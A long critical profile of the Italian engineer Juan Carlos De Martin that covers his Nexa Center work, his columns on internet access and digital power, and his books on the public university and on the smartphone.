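# Juan Carlos De Martin on AI, universities and digital power

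## The Nexa Center and the newspaper columns, from 2006

Juan Carlos De Martin is an Italian computer engineer, a full professor at the Politecnico di Torino (the technical university of Turin) and a writer on the politics of digital technology. In November 2006 he and the jurist Marco Ricolfi founded the Nexa Center for Internet and Society, a research centre at the Politecnico that he still co-directs. He wrote columns for two national newspapers, La Stampa (2010 to 2016, and again in 2020 and 2021) and la Repubblica (2016 to 2019). He took up the same concerns in two books for general readers, *Università futura* (2017) and *Contro lo smartphone* (2023), and has lately written a good deal about artificial intelligence. He often argues that citizens should have a say in how the technology they live with works.

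### Career and posts

De Martin started out in speech coding, the compression of voice signals for transmission over a phone line or a network. According to his CV dated 9 August 2023, published by the Italian prime minister's office, he took his degree at the Politecnico in 1991 and his doctorate there in 1996. He then spent two years at Texas Instruments in Dallas, developing voice technology for mobile, satellite and internet telephony, and seven years at Italy's National Research Council. He has taught at the Politecnico since 2005.

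De Martin still holds the professorship. Mingori (2025) introduced him by that title in a December 2025 interview for the weekly TPI, and the Politecnico di Torino's publication record for him, *De Martin, Juan Carlos*, includes work from 2026. He was vice-rector for culture and communication from March 2018 to June 2023. During that term he devised the 2019 Festival della Tecnologia, a public festival on technology and society with 160 events and about 50,000 attendances. Its success led to Biennale Tecnologia. He curated the 2020 and 2022 editions, and his 2023 CV lists him as still in that role. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society made him a fellow in May 2011 and a faculty associate in 2015, and he was still a faculty associate in August 2023.

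### What the Nexa Center does, and what it taught

The centre grew out of a group of engineers, lawyers and economists who began working together in Turin in 2003. According to the centre, the group's first project was the Italian version of the Creative Commons licences, which let authors permit copying and reuse in advance. Harvard's centre was the model for the Nexa Center. From 2007 to 2011 De Martin coordinated COMMUNIA, an EU-funded network of 50 organisations working on the digital public domain (works that anybody may use freely). In 2008 the centre began Neubot, a research project on net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. It also played a key part in launching one of Europe's first public data portals in 2010. By December 2017 its annual conference had turned to the ethics and governance of AI, according to La Stampa's *Dove va l'intelligenza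 artificiale?* (2017).

In both copyright licensing and net neutrality, whoever owns a bottleneck, such as a catalogue of works or a cable, can decide what everybody else may do. Much of Nexa's early work consisted of finding ways to reduce that power.

De Martin brought this to engineering students through a course called "Rivoluzione digitale". He announced it in September 2011 in *corso "rivoluzione digitale" al Politecnico*, saying he would be teaching, for the first time in an organised way, at least part of what he thought he had learned about the internet and society. Classes began on 21 March 2012, according to his message to Nexa's mailing list that day, *oggi inizia il corso "Rivoluzione Digitale"* (2012), though the centre's own history puts the start in April. In the message he called the course the first formal teaching to come directly out of the centre. The course was an elective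 for first-year students, so future engineers could consider the social questions before they specialised. Centro Nexa's *Tag*, an index of his work, describes the aim as educating engineers and architects "as digital individuals", through knowledge from several disciplines and practical skills for the online world.

The course ended in 2020, and its successors dealt less with practical skills and more with politics. In Centro Nexa's *Digital technologies and society*, a master's course that began in 2019, students consider how information technology affects society and how society shapes its development. In 2022 De Martin taught "Politica e Tecnica" (politics and technology) with the philosopher Massimo Cuono, as one of 24 courses in a programme compulsory for all engineering students. His newspaper columns had made a similar shift rather earlier.

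### Italians left offline

In his first years at La Stampa, De Martin wrote mostly about what Italy lacked. *La legge che zittirà i blogger* ("The law that will silence bloggers", 28 July 2010) starts from the observation that the internet had made free speech, an aspiration at least as old as classical Greece, almost fully achievable at little cost. In *Le tre zavorre che frenano l'Internet tricolore* (30 December 2010), he welcomed the government's move to repeal most of an article of the Pisanu decree, an anti-terrorism measure that required people to show an identity document to get online in public places. He also proposed a national digital agenda, because he thought poor infrastructure, a cultural gap and an economic gap still held the country back. He returned to the subject in February 2011 with *Agenda digitale l'Italia è in ritardo*, which contrasted Italy's delay with the European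 Commission's digital agenda of May 2010, a plan with targets and deadlines for every member state.

De Martin states this early position most clearly in his column of 14 July 2011, *Missione di soccorso per l'Italia non digitale* ("Rescue mission for non-digital Italy"). The day before, the research institute Censis had released a summary of its yearly report on Italians and the media. De Martin writes that the figures are moving in the right direction, but that the absolute levels are still among the worst in the developed world, with deep inequalities within Italy. He places young and educated Italians at northern European levels, and the old and the disadvantaged at those of a developing country.

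Censis' *I media personali nell'era digitale* (2011) counted anyone who went online at least once a week as an internet user. By that measure, 53.1% of Italians were users, up from 47% in 2009 and more than half for the first time. The figure was 87.4% among people aged 14 to 29 and 15.1% among those aged 65 to 80. It was 72.2% among people with a secondary diploma or a degree and 37.7% among those who had stopped at elementary or middle school. The inequality was real and very large, but it is harder to tell how much of it was due to schooling, since older Italians also had less schooling on average and Censis reported the two splits separately. De Martin made the comparisons with northern Europe and developing countries himself; the Censis figures compare only Italians.

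His "right direction" deserves more doubt than he gave it. Weekly internet use was growing, but Censis also found that the share of people who had made the internet a settled part of their media habits barely changed, from 48.7% in 2009 to 48.0% in 2011. Only 9.7% used the internet to deal with public offices, including those who had someone else do it for them, and 3.9% to book a medical visit. Istat's *Cittadini e nuove tecnologie* (2011), the official statistics, put household access at 54.5% and broadband at 45.8%, both up on the year before, but found that the gaps between regions and social groups had stayed stable for almost all the goods and services it tracked.

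In this argument, the harm is that some people are excluded from the benefits of the internet, and the state ought to help them catch up. The argument does not identify anyone as having too much power. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Giovani schiavi di internet e anziani esclusi* reports a later finding by the research institute Eurispes that 43.5% of older Italians use the internet regularly, and that many struggle with the digital identity systems now used to access public services. The surveys are not strictly comparable, but a larger share of old people is online than in 2011, and being offline is probably a greater disadvantage than it was then.

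### Turing and the infosphere

De Martin devoted his column of 11 September 2012 to philosophy. Luciano Floridi, then a philosopher at Oxford, was in Turin that evening to present a book on the information revolution, with De Martin as one of the two discussants. Floridi was to speak at Nexa the next day. The column, *Uomini e macchine, tutti nella stessa infosfera* ("people and machines, all in the same infosphere"), opens with the death of Alan Turing in 1954. De Martin credits Turing with the Turing machine, the conceptual model behind the modern computer, and the Turing test, the thought experiment that set off the study of artificial intelligence. He then turns to Floridi's larger claim that Turing changed how humanity conceives of itself.

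Elledici (2022), a Catholic publisher, sets out the steps in the reasoning. Copernicus removed human beings from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of living things, and Freud from the centre of their own minds. Floridi adds Turing, after whom people are no longer at the centre of the infosphere, which is roughly all information together with the people and machines that process it.

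This is a way of arranging history, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. It does give readers of the other columns a different picture of the internet, as an environment rather than an appliance. Once work, news and public offices have moved into an environment, someone shut out of it misses most of what goes on, which is a greater loss than the convenience of an appliance. A weakness of this picture is that people tend to treat an environment as given, rather than as something they can vote on. De Martin's later columns on power depend on rejecting that attitude.

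### From access to control

De Martin was concerned with control of the network from the beginning. His *Le sfide per la neutralita' di Internet*, on net neutrality, appeared on 31 August 2010, within weeks of the column about bloggers. In May 2012 he urged parliament and government to take great care in choosing the heads of Italy's communications and privacy authorities. Their terms last seven years, and he expected decisive choices in that time about the internet and personal data, "the new oil".

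De Martin did change whom he worried about, and in October 2012 it was governments. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in whose standards work he had once taken part, was due to hold a conference in Dubai, and formal proposals would have put the agency in charge of internet governance. De Martin, Oddenino and Rodotà (2012) published an appeal in La Stampa for governance that directly involves all stakeholders, a model they said could be improved but was also one of the main reasons for the network's success. Within days, two ministers, Terzi and Passera (2012), replied in *Internet freedom our challenge*, agreeing that intergovernmental regulation would open the way to political censorship.

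A year later, companies had become De Martin's main concern. In November 2013 he told Nexa's mailing list that the guiding light was still to reduce concentrations of power over the internet, whether the danger was a telephone company, Google or some future actor. He added that the real problem was how to do it. In *La politica scelga su Internet* (24 November 2014), he addressed Italian politicians, who he said had not understood that decisions about such a pervasive medium are among the most important political questions.

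In 2014 the president of the Chamber of Deputies set up a commission on rights and duties on the internet, coordinated by the jurist Stefano Rodotà, and De Martin belonged to the small group that drafted its first text. His essay from this period, *Verso una Costituzione per Internet*, argues that digital rights need constitutional protection, as one pillar of a wider political response. De Martin writes that the same technology can free people or control them. A network lets people work from a terrace by the sea and brings jobs within reach of disabled people, but it also lets employers expect replies at night and firms look for an engineer in Malaysia or Vietnam who will accept three euros an hour. The outcome depends on law, money and politics as much as on engineering, so experts cannot settle the matter among themselves. Meanwhile, platforms (the services that other people and firms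 must go through to reach one another) are setting the limits of public debate with proprietary algorithms, generally built to maximise advertising revenue. Lack of access now appears only as an aside, when he notes that not everyone is online, "especially in Italy".

The Politecnico di Torino (2014) announced a four-month public consultation on the draft, and the commission published the final Declaration of Internet Rights on 28 July 2015. Three days later, De Martin published *Internet, la Carta c'è. Ora bisogna applicarla* (2015), whose title means that the charter exists and must now be applied. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Internet ha i suoi diritti mancano ancora i doveri* pointed out that the Declaration was soft law, with no binding force, and could at most steer the internet's growth culturally.

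### Does the internet belong to the sovereign people?

De Martin made the argument most fully in *Sarà la forza delle democrazie a plasmare il futuro di Internet*, published in La Stampa on 21 January 2016. That day he also opened the new term of Turin's Scuola per la Buona Politica, a school of politics, with a lecture on the internet and power. In the article he distinguishes the power *of* the internet, power *in* it and power *over* it. The internet has power because it is the world's most important infrastructure and can influence what billions of people think and feel. Power in the internet is digital power, the ability to decide how networks, devices and services work and so what their users can do. He leaves open whether cable owners, phone makers, software producers or platforms such as Facebook and YouTube hold most of this digital power. Companies fight billion-euro lawsuits over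 its distribution.

Power over the internet means making the strategic choices about the network as a whole. De Martin argues that the network "is not a natural phenomenon". Human beings planned it, built it and run it, so it could have been different and can still change. Somebody therefore makes these choices, and he argues that in a democracy it can only be the sovereign people, the one legitimate source of authority.

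De Martin acknowledges that national borders pose a problem. Under the Italian constitution the people exercise their sovereignty as a nation, but the network is global and there is no global people to make the decision. He also thinks the internet does not fit easily among the matters that states settle by treaty, such as trade, because it affects individual lives and rights so deeply that it needs real democratic control. He is therefore asking for democratic control at a global scale, where by his own account no democracy exists. His solution is to rely on human rights, as Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, had long urged and as the Chamber of Deputies had attempted with a motion in favour of the Declaration.

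Rights cover part of the gap. They bar network operators from doing certain things to users, but they leave open many ways of building a network, such as where the cables go or what a platform shows first. Strategic choices are mostly between these permitted options.

Private ownership is a weaker objection than it looks, because De Martin is arguing about who has the right to decide, and his complaint is that companies are deciding. Ordinary law already applies online, as he had insisted in *Un'ombra lunga sulla rete* (2011), an article for Il Sole 24 Ore, and the 2016 column mentions parliaments legislating on neutrality and European courts intervening more and more often. But companies decide first, in private, and legislators respond afterwards. Foreign companies are even harder to control. American voters can elect the legislature with the most direct power over Facebook, while Italian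 voters can influence the company mainly through its business in Italy. De Martin's claim holds up as a standard of legitimacy, but he explains little about who could carry out the people's decision.

It is also hard to reconcile with the appeal of 2012. Governance by all stakeholders gives companies a say that no voter granted them, and De Martin does not mention the model in 2016. One could reconcile the two by treating stakeholder governance as second best in a world without a global people, though he does not say so. The ministers' worry about censorship also still applies, since authoritarian governments will claim any power over the network that a democracy claims for itself. De Martin does acknowledge the stakes in the column's last sentence, where he writes that the strength or weakness of our democracies will shape the network's future.

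De Martin spent October 2016 in Paris, researching digital power at the Collège d'études mondiales. In July 2018 la Repubblica ran his column under the headline "I veri padroni digitali" ("The real digital masters"). Newspapers write their own headlines, as he had complained in 2010, but this one matched his turn towards digital power.

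## Università futura: the case for a democratic public university, 2017 to 2023

While his columns were turning to digital power, De Martin, a university professor, was also writing a book about the university. According to the Nexa Center, he began it in 2011 during a stay at Harvard, where Charles Nesson of the Berkman Center had seen early on that the internet would bring universities both trouble and opportunities. In *Università futura*, published in February 2017, he asks roughly what he had asked about the internet, namely who decides what universities are for and when citizens got a say.

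De Martin argues in *Università futura* (2017) that Italians write a good deal about universities but very little about their purpose, because most of them think it obvious that a university prepares people for work. He traces this view back to the Middle Ages, when Italian universities trained jurists for the papacy, the empire and the free cities. The Renaissance humanists had a broader idea of education that included forming a personality and learning to live well, but few of them held university posts. He sees another missed chance after the Second World War. The new republic needed people able to act as citizens, and the jurist Piero Calamandrei called the school an organ of constitutional rank, but politicians mostly argued about public versus private schools.

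### Six challenges

Before saying what a university should be, De Martin sets out six problems he thinks it will have to help with over the next ten or twenty years. Five are global: democracy, the environment, technology (where he also discusses AI), the economy and geopolitics. The sixth is the future of Italy. He admits the choice is partly arbitrary, and he leaves out terrorism because he regards it as nearly always an effect of the other problems. When he presented the book at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on 1 March 2017, the talk's title mentioned only the five global problems, as Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Five global challenges and the role of the university* (2017) records.

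De Martin's argument depends mainly on the democratic challenge. In what he calls a weak democracy, citizens vote every few years for candidates whom party leaders have largely chosen, and otherwise leave politics alone. In a substantive democracy they also take part between elections, through referendums, petitions and public deliberation, and policy broadly follows what the majority wants. He thinks Western countries moved towards substantive democracy between 1945 and 1975, and away from it once Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan came to power. Unlike weak democracy, which can manage with citizens who behave like occasional shoppers, substantive democracy needs people who have been educated to follow an argument, judge evidence and imagine alternatives.

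De Martin also sets a task for each of the other challenges. Universities should study the effects of global warming, pay more attention to citizens' concerns when developing technology, make it easier to work across disciplines so that people can understand world politics, and work on Italian problems such as poverty in the South. Economists should face the failures of their discipline after the crash that began in 2007.

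That last task is hard to reconcile with his demand that universities supply society with impartial knowledge. He wants economics to abandon an "orthodoxy" that he partly blames for the crisis, and a university that adopted this as its mission would be taking a side in an unresolved dispute. He would probably answer that every choice about education is political, as he says elsewhere in the book. That is a good argument for including several schools of economics in a department, but a much weaker one for deciding in advance which of them has failed.

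### Two markets

De Martin begins his explanation of why universities narrowed their purpose with two features that make them easy to redirect. They depend on the state for money, and even rich private American universities rely partly on public research grants, tax relief and student aid. Their teaching and research can also serve very different ends, so they can change direction more easily than hospitals can. In his view, universities in all the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, have spent forty years moving towards the same goal, usefulness to the economy, and have adopted the structure of companies along the way.

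Governments then had to make universities compete, and De Martin describes this step most carefully. A market for students needs customers who pay. In February 1967 Reagan, the new governor of California, cut the state university's funding, which forced it to raise fees that had been close to zero. Students who pay a lot, especially with borrowed money, tend to choose courses by expected salary. They come to see a degree as a private investment, which makes it seem reasonable to charge them more. Customers also need a way to compare universities, which rankings provide. *U.S. News & World Report* published its first ranking in 1983.

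In the other market, the state is the only buyer, and universities, departments and individual researchers compete for public money. The state sets the criteria, changes them often and, in Italy, generally reveals them after the period under assessment has ended. Universities therefore try to guess what the ministry wants. Researchers publish as much as they can on ever narrower subjects, and the bureaucracy grows to measure them all.

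De Martin's account of public funding fits Italy better than his account of fees, since Italian students do not carry American levels of debt. But "market" is a slightly misleading word for the funding system, as he half concedes when he remarks how far it is from Adam Smith. Any public system has one main payer, including the better-funded one he would like. The damage he describes comes from rules that are crude, unstable and retroactive. A government could address part of his complaint by publishing stable criteria in advance while still making universities compete, but he would still object to the competition itself.

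He treats the American Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 as an early case of the same politics. The Act let universities patent inventions from federally funded research. De Martin writes that such inventions had always gone straight into the public domain before then. This overstates the change, because federal agencies often held the patents and some already allowed universities to do so. He has better evidence on what followed, citing the conclusion of Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, in 2004 that only a few very rich and prestigious universities had gained from patenting, while the rest on average did not recover their administrative costs. A university needs many patents to have a decent chance of owning the one that pays for all the others, as Google's did for Stanford.

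De Martin infers from this that the real aim was probably to make academics think like businesspeople and to break the scientific norm of sharing results, which the sociologist Robert Merton had called "communism". The inference is weak, because Congress passed the Act mainly to get inventions into use. Poor returns for universities therefore do not show that it failed at its purpose, let alone that it had a hidden one. His other evidence is the Powell memorandum of 1971, which urged American business to make universities more responsive to its needs. The memorandum shows that somebody had such an aim, but not that the people who wrote the patent law shared it.

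Research funding has moved the same way. Money that individual researchers can spend as they like has shrunk, in some years in Italy to nothing, while competitive calls favour projects that promise applications. Scientists respond by making safe improvements to established lines of work, and a scholar of Greek literature has no applications to promise. De Martin wants to protect free research, meaning practical or theoretical research whose direction the researcher chooses. The computer scientist Rocco De Nicola makes much the same complaint in *Il soffocamento delle università e l'impoverimento del Paese continuano*, a more recent set of slides with data up to 2024. He argues that a decade of emphasis on links with industry is destroying the basic research that modern industrial economies have depended on.

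De Martin is less careful about academic jobs. He compares a German plan for 1,000 tenure-track professorships over fifteen years with the roughly 27,000 doctorates Germany awards each year, and calculates that there are 397 new doctors for every stable post. But he counts only the posts that one federal programme would fund, and many people with doctorates never wanted to be professors. He also suspects that governments deliberately overproduced doctorates to create a pool of low-paid, insecure researchers. Italy instead cut doctoral places from 15,733 in 2006 to 8,737 in 2016, and he objects to that too. The two complaints can both be right, because he wants more permanent posts as well as more doctorates, but the Italian cut is evidence against a plan shared by governments.

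### How good are Italian universities?

The Italian press and politicians of the time described the country's universities as bloated, cheap, corrupt and mediocre. De Martin answers mostly with numbers, many from the OECD's *Education at a Glance 2015*.

| Measure | Italy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on universities, share of GDP | 0.9% | OECD average 1.2% |
| People aged 25 to 64 with a degree | 17% | OECD average 33% |
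| People aged 25 to 34 with a degree | 24% | OECD average 41% |
| Students per teacher | 19 | OECD average 16 |
| Higher education institutions per million people | 1.6 | Germany 3.9, France 8.4 |
| Permanent academic staff after the cuts | 52,000 | 63,000 in 2008 |
| Scientific publications, 1996 to 2015 | 8th in the world | |

Italy had the lowest share of young graduates among 34 countries. The share has probably risen since, though not by enough to close the gap. Anagnia's *Ambiente, sanità, lavoro, scuola, università* (2023), a local news item about a conference, puts graduates at 20.1% of people aged 25 to 64 in Italy, against 32.8% in the European Union. De Martin may even have understated the loss of staff. Massimiliano Tortora, who discussed De Martin's book along with three others from 2017, reports in *L'università italiana tra compiti e mission* that the number of permanent teachers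 fell from 62,753 in 2008 to 50,369 in 2015, a drop of almost a fifth.

Italy's eighth place in publications calls for more caution, because a large, rich country will publish a lot whatever the quality of its universities. Output relative to funding supports De Martin's case better, and he cites a British government report to place Italy among the most productive countries in the world on that measure. He is also relying on the kind of count that, a few pages earlier, he blames for pushing researchers to publish regardless of quality.

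His defence against university rankings is more original. Germany and Italy have many universities of fairly similar standing, while England and the United States have a few elite ones that take the top places. He says nobody would judge a health service by whether it had one famous hospital, and that a university system shouldn't be judged that way either. Money explains much of the remaining gap in the rankings. Harvard's operating costs in 2012 were equal to 44% of the ordinary state grant for 66 Italian universities. The Politecnico di Torino spent 208 million euros in 2015, while ETH Zurich spent 1,464 million. Even so, 21 Italian universities made the Shanghai ranking's top 500 in 2014.

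The cuts began with a law that parliament passed in August 2008, a month before Lehman Brothers failed, so the financial crash cannot have been the original reason. The law cut the ordinary grant by 63.5 million euros in 2009, and the cut rose to 455 million a year from 2013. Later governments stopped universities from replacing most of the professors who retired. Over a similar period, state spending on universities rose by 23% in Germany and fell by 22% in Italy, according to the newspaper summary of a report edited by the economist Viesti (2016), *Atenei, i mille volti di un grande fallimento*. De Martin also notes that new enrolments between 2003 and 2013 held steady in the North but fell by 29.9% in the South.

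He thinks the only rational explanation is a plan for a smaller system, with a few well-funded centres, mostly in the North, and teaching-only universities elsewhere. He has some support, since he reports that a member of the national evaluation agency's first board told la Repubblica much the same in 2012. But he admits he cannot explain why four rather different governments followed the same policy. They may simply have found universities an easy place to save money. His democratic objection holds either way, because no government had openly proposed such a system and won approval for it.

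### The dispute with Giavazzi and Perotti

Two economists represent the opposing case in the book. Francesco Giavazzi wrote in the *Corriere della Sera* in October 2010 that Italy could no longer afford an almost free university and had too many professors. Roberto Perotti's *L'università truccata* (2008, "The rigged university") brought the charge of nepotism to national attention.

There is a serious argument that higher fees, with generous grants for poor students, could be fairer. Graduates earn more than other people, as De Martin accepts, and they come disproportionately from better-off families. When general taxation pays for their degrees, people who never went to university subsidise people who will be richer than they are.

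De Martin replies that Italian fees were already the third highest in Europe, after England and the Netherlands, and that student aid barely existed. The ranking shows that Italian universities were not "almost free" by European standards, but it doesn't settle what fees should be. Much of Europe charges little or nothing, so even the third-highest fees could be modest. The lack of grants is the stronger argument, because raising fees first and promising grants for later would keep out the people the reform was supposed to treat fairly. He adds that an educated population benefits everybody, including those who didn't go to university, so taxpayers get something for their money. That justifies a subsidy, but he doesn't try to say how large it should be.

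De Martin's argument about the number of professors is much stronger than Giavazzi's claim that Italy had too many. Only four OECD countries had more students per teacher, and De Martin says Italy's position was about the same when Giavazzi wrote. That ratio can overstate a shortage of teachers where many enrolled students rarely attend, and the professors may have been in the wrong places or subjects, but neither objection shows that there were too many of them.

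He is least convincing about nepotism. He accepts that real cases occurred, particularly in certain universities and disciplines, but says newspapers used them to smear a whole profession just as governments were cutting its budget. That may well be true, but the newspapers' motives don't show how common nepotism was. He mentions a figure of 2.3%, which the rector of Rome's La Sapienza had quoted from a Chicago study, but declines to vouch for it. He also points out that children often follow their parents' trade, as the economist James Galbraith followed his father John Kenneth. But the younger Galbraith made his career in Texas and his father's was at Harvard, so the example can help explain why economists' children become economists, but not why they get jobs in their parents' departments.

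Even if Perotti is entirely right about rigged appointments, the cuts are a poor remedy. Blocking recruitment does not make it honest, and a well-placed relative probably gives a candidate a greater advantage when there are fewer jobs.

### The student, knowledge and democracy

De Martin proposes replacing the narrowed university with one that has responsibilities to the student, to knowledge and to democratic society. He models it on the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott's picture of a university as a conversation, with no fixed end and no winner, among scholars who live close to one another.

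De Martin puts students first and wants universities to educate them as persons and citizens as well as workers. Educating the person means helping students know themselves and form a view of the world, including a sense that it could be different. Some people object that values are for families and churches to teach. De Martin answers that the university should supply tools, time and company, and never promote one outlook over another. Others say that students arrive already formed. He replies that this was only ever true of a privileged few, and that, according to brain research, development continues until about age 25.

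To educate students as citizens, De Martin would put the Italian constitution at the centre of courses that combine history, economics, sociology and technology. Students would also practise arguing in public, spotting fallacies, weighing sources and interpreting an opponent's words charitably. Five years later, he taught "Politica e Tecnica" to engineers in a compulsory programme that comes close to this proposal.

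De Martin argues that a broad education also benefits the worker, because nobody can predict which skills will be in demand in five years. Italian students choose a subject at nineteen and study little else. He would make first degrees broad and leave specialisation to the master's and the doctorate, as American colleges do. He calls it barely credible that law or engineering courses teach the skills employers say they want, such as solving complex problems. That seems unfair to the engineering students he teaches.

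The American model also has a more practical problem. By De Martin's own account, only 19% of American students finish their four-year degree in four years, and the average is about six. Italy's worst figure is its number of graduates. Broader degrees might attract people who dislike the present narrow ones, or they might just take longer, and he offers no evidence either way. His main remedy for the shortage is not a curriculum change but a decade of large public investment to raise the share of young people with degrees to the OECD average, then 41%. Italy's official target for 2020 was 26 to 27% of people aged 30 to 34.

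De Martin bases the university's responsibility to knowledge on what he calls the long view. Companies and governments think about the next few years, whereas universities have been preserving, passing on and extending knowledge for almost a thousand years. They can therefore look after the interests of people not yet born. Nobody knows which fields will matter, and a discipline that dies out is hard to revive, so he recommends keeping a kind of ecological diversity of knowledge. This is a good reason to keep every field alive somewhere, but it helps much less in deciding how many departments a country needs in a field such as early medieval history.

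Universities owe democratic society reliable knowledge, possible solutions to pressing problems and a place where people can meet to discuss public questions, while staying out of party competition. De Martin gives them almost constitutional rank, alongside the other bodies that stand between citizens and the government. He attributes what went wrong to universities depending on the state and bending to it, and his extreme example is Germany in the 1930s. He sees this problem clearly as history but doesn't solve it. More public money would leave universities just as dependent. Money with fewer conditions would help, but a later government could put the conditions back.

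De Martin gives digital technology a subordinate role, calling it a "faithful handmaid". He argues that people should first decide what kind of society they want, then what kind of university, and only then which tools would help. He defines a university as a physical place where people think together, so in his view online teaching can add to it but not replace it. He is keener on using the internet to share what universities know. He filled his footnotes with sources that anyone can read online for free, and published the book under a Creative Commons licence. In November 2017 he pointed Nexa's mailing list to a free copy in a message titled *Libro "Università futura" disponibile online*.

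### Reception

Reviews were mostly positive. La Voce di New York's *Juan Carlos De Martin e l'università futura per il rilancio dell'Italia* (2018), an article about a presentation at Harvard, calls his thinking lucid and precise. The cultural magazine Doppiozero recommended the book as a valuable chance to learn and think, but complained that the cover looked like an advertisement for eye drops. Tortora found that everyone now expects universities to contribute to social and economic progress, but that people disagree about what kind of contribution they should make. De Martin argues one side of that disagreement, which better figures on staffing or fees would not resolve.

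The reviewer in Doppiozero also remarked that hardly anyone outside universities takes an interest in them, which matters because De Martin's plan depends partly on public demand. He thinks better-off universities could start to change on their own, but that the rest need new laws and different incentives from the ministry, and he hopes students, professors and ordinary citizens will demand these loudly enough to get them. Academics, at least, are still making the case. Casavecchia, Pitzalis and Poliandri (2025), in *L'università dall'autonomia all'eteronomia*, collect studies of how competition and performance measurement have changed Italian universities over thirty years. Funding may soon tighten again. Laura Polverari, in *100 Ideas for the Italian University*, expects public universities to face worse difficulties now that the boost from Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan has run out.

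## The smartphone, platform power and European digital policy, 2018 to 2024

In *Università futura*, De Martin wanted digital technology to serve purposes people had already chosen. His second book, *Contro lo smartphone* ("Against the smartphone"), examines a machine that people can no longer easily refuse. It came out in September 2023 with the subtitle "For a more democratic technology" and a preface by Gustavo Zagrebelsky, a former president of Italy's Constitutional Court. On Nexa's mailing list, De Martin described the book as a kind of political economy of the smartphone as it really exists, along with possible alternatives. He promised to release the text a year later, and Valeria Bergantino eventually told the list where to download it for free.

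De Martin had been writing about digital power for years, mostly for readers who already cared about it, and writing about the smartphone was a good way to reach everyone else. In *La macchina più utilizzata nella storia dell'umanità*, a talk given at a presentation of the book, Giulio De Petra (2024) says the book interests the Centro per la riforma dello Stato, a political research centre in Rome, because it can reach beyond experts. He argues that studies of digital technology usually circulate among specialists, while De Martin starts from the most widely used tool in the world and avoids technical language.

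*Un altro telefonino è possibile (forse)* (Gravino, 2023), an interview with De Martin for la Repubblica's weekly magazine, cites the book's figure of 15.2 billion smartphones sold since the first iPhone in 2007, compared with five billion personal computers. About 6.84 billion phones were in use by roughly four billion people, half of humanity. Google's Android ran on 71.8% of the phones and Apple's iOS on 27.6%. The interview also gives a figure of 115 million cars sold over the same years, which cannot be right because about that many are sold worldwide in two years.

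### From the mine to the shop

De Martin begins with the smartphone's materials, which are about 40% metal, 40% plastic and 20% ceramics and other materials. A phone contains at least 70 of the 83 non-radioactive elements. Companies have to mine, refine and assemble all of these, so the supply chain is extremely long. He told Gravino that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had shown how such a chain can break, and that Western governments hoping to become independent of China would need decades to do so.

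Antonio Casilli's *Against the Smartphone* (2024), a review in the newspaper il manifesto, follows the book's route from Congolese mines to Chinese assembly plants and Californian design offices. Casilli, a sociologist, is a research associate at the Nexa Center and a friendly reviewer. He writes that the mines produce lithium, whereas the book refers to cobalt, the battery metal for which Congo is the main source. More usefully, he places De Martin alongside Jack Qiu, whose *Goodbye iSlave* (2016) deals with the workers who make Apple's products. The supply chain involves workers as well as minerals, so even a phone designed to respect its owner fully could come from a factory that treats its workers badly.

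People replace their phones after about two years on average, according to the review in La Civiltà Cattolica, a Jesuit journal. Manufacturing causes most of a phone's lifetime emissions, so keeping each phone for four years would roughly halve the environmental damage.

De Martin concludes that the smartphone is the symbolic object of a "specific form of globalised capitalism". De Petra would like more research on this idea, and places the phone after textiles, with which capitalism began, and cars, with which it expanded. He also reads the pages on materials as proof that a multipolar world is irreversible, but they show only that no country can easily make a smartphone alone. De Petra insists that the emblem of the digital age is the phone and not the computer. The supply chain can't explain this, because a laptop's is much the same, so the reason has to lie in what happens after the phone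 is sold.

### The owner's limited control

De Martin divides the history of computing into three phases. The first computers were large, expensive machines kept by governments and operated by "priests in white coats". The personal computer came out of the libertarian 1970s, and its owner could take it apart and install any program. He calls the smartphone the "neoliberal descendant" of the PC because, although it looks even more personal, it gives its owners limited control while it monitors and manipulates them.

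This is slightly too favorable to the PC. Microsoft dominated that market in the 1990s about as thoroughly as Apple and Google dominate phones now, and it used its position against rivals such as the browser maker Netscape. But it could not stop customers from installing Netscape. Until European law limited its control, Apple decided which programs iPhone owners could install, and it took a commission on many of the sales.

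De Martin told Gravino that replacing a phone's software is practically impossible even for an expert. This is nearly true of iPhones but exaggerated for some Android models, on which hobbyists regularly install independent systems. His warning that the attempt may leave the phone useless is more accurate, since Apple and Google also run the app stores.

Dozens of companies design smartphones, so La Civiltà Cattolica is wrong to say that two American firms designed them all. Samsung and Xiaomi sell enormous numbers of phones but still depend on Google's software and app store, which shows that a company can have platform power without making the product.

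### Effects on users

The book opens with eleven members of a family, five adults and six adolescents, sitting by the sea on a Greek island, all staring at their phones for several minutes. De Martin uses the scene to show how strongly the device attracts people, and he thinks companies design it to do so.

He then turns to the harms of smartphone use. La Civiltà Cattolica reports from the book that average use reached five hours a day in 2022, 9% more than the year before and about a third of waking life. He lists pain from bent necks and overworked thumbs, sleep disturbed by bright screens at night, early cataracts and retinal damage. He also lists depression, low self-esteem, suicidal behaviour and isolation in the generation that grew up with phones.

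The evidence for these claims varies greatly. It is uncontroversial that using a phone can make thumbs sore, but the American Academy of Ophthalmology says there is no good evidence that light from screens damages the eyes. Depression among young people rose as smartphones spread, but researchers disagree about how much of the rise is due to phones, and lonely people may simply use them more. De Martin's political argument does not depend on the answer, because two companies would control smartphones even if they were harmless.

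De Petra prefers a passage on photography, where De Martin observes that the ability to take pictures has become an obligation, as if a friend were not quite there without a selfie. No survey supports this observation about social habits, but it probably persuades more readers than the point about cataracts does.

### Four objections

Just before publication, De Martin, in *Nemico smartphone* (17 September 2023), an article for la Repubblica, set out four objections.

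De Martin begins by arguing that it has become hard, and sometimes impossible, to work, shop, study, bank, travel or deal with the state without a smartphone. He thinks no machine, including the car, has ever been so indispensable to individuals, and he asks whether people want their status as rights holders to depend on owning one. The machine is a phone today, but it could be glasses, a ring or a chip under the skin. Someone in an American suburb might disagree about the car. If they are right, the car is a warning, because whole regions came to depend on it through thousands of small decisions about roads and shops, and hardly anyone voted on the result.

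He also worries that a society that puts so many functions on one device, with no systematic alternative, will be in trouble when the network fails, and he suggests a solar storm as a possible cause. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 confirmed his concern. Mobile networks failed over large areas within hours, and people without cash struggled to buy food.

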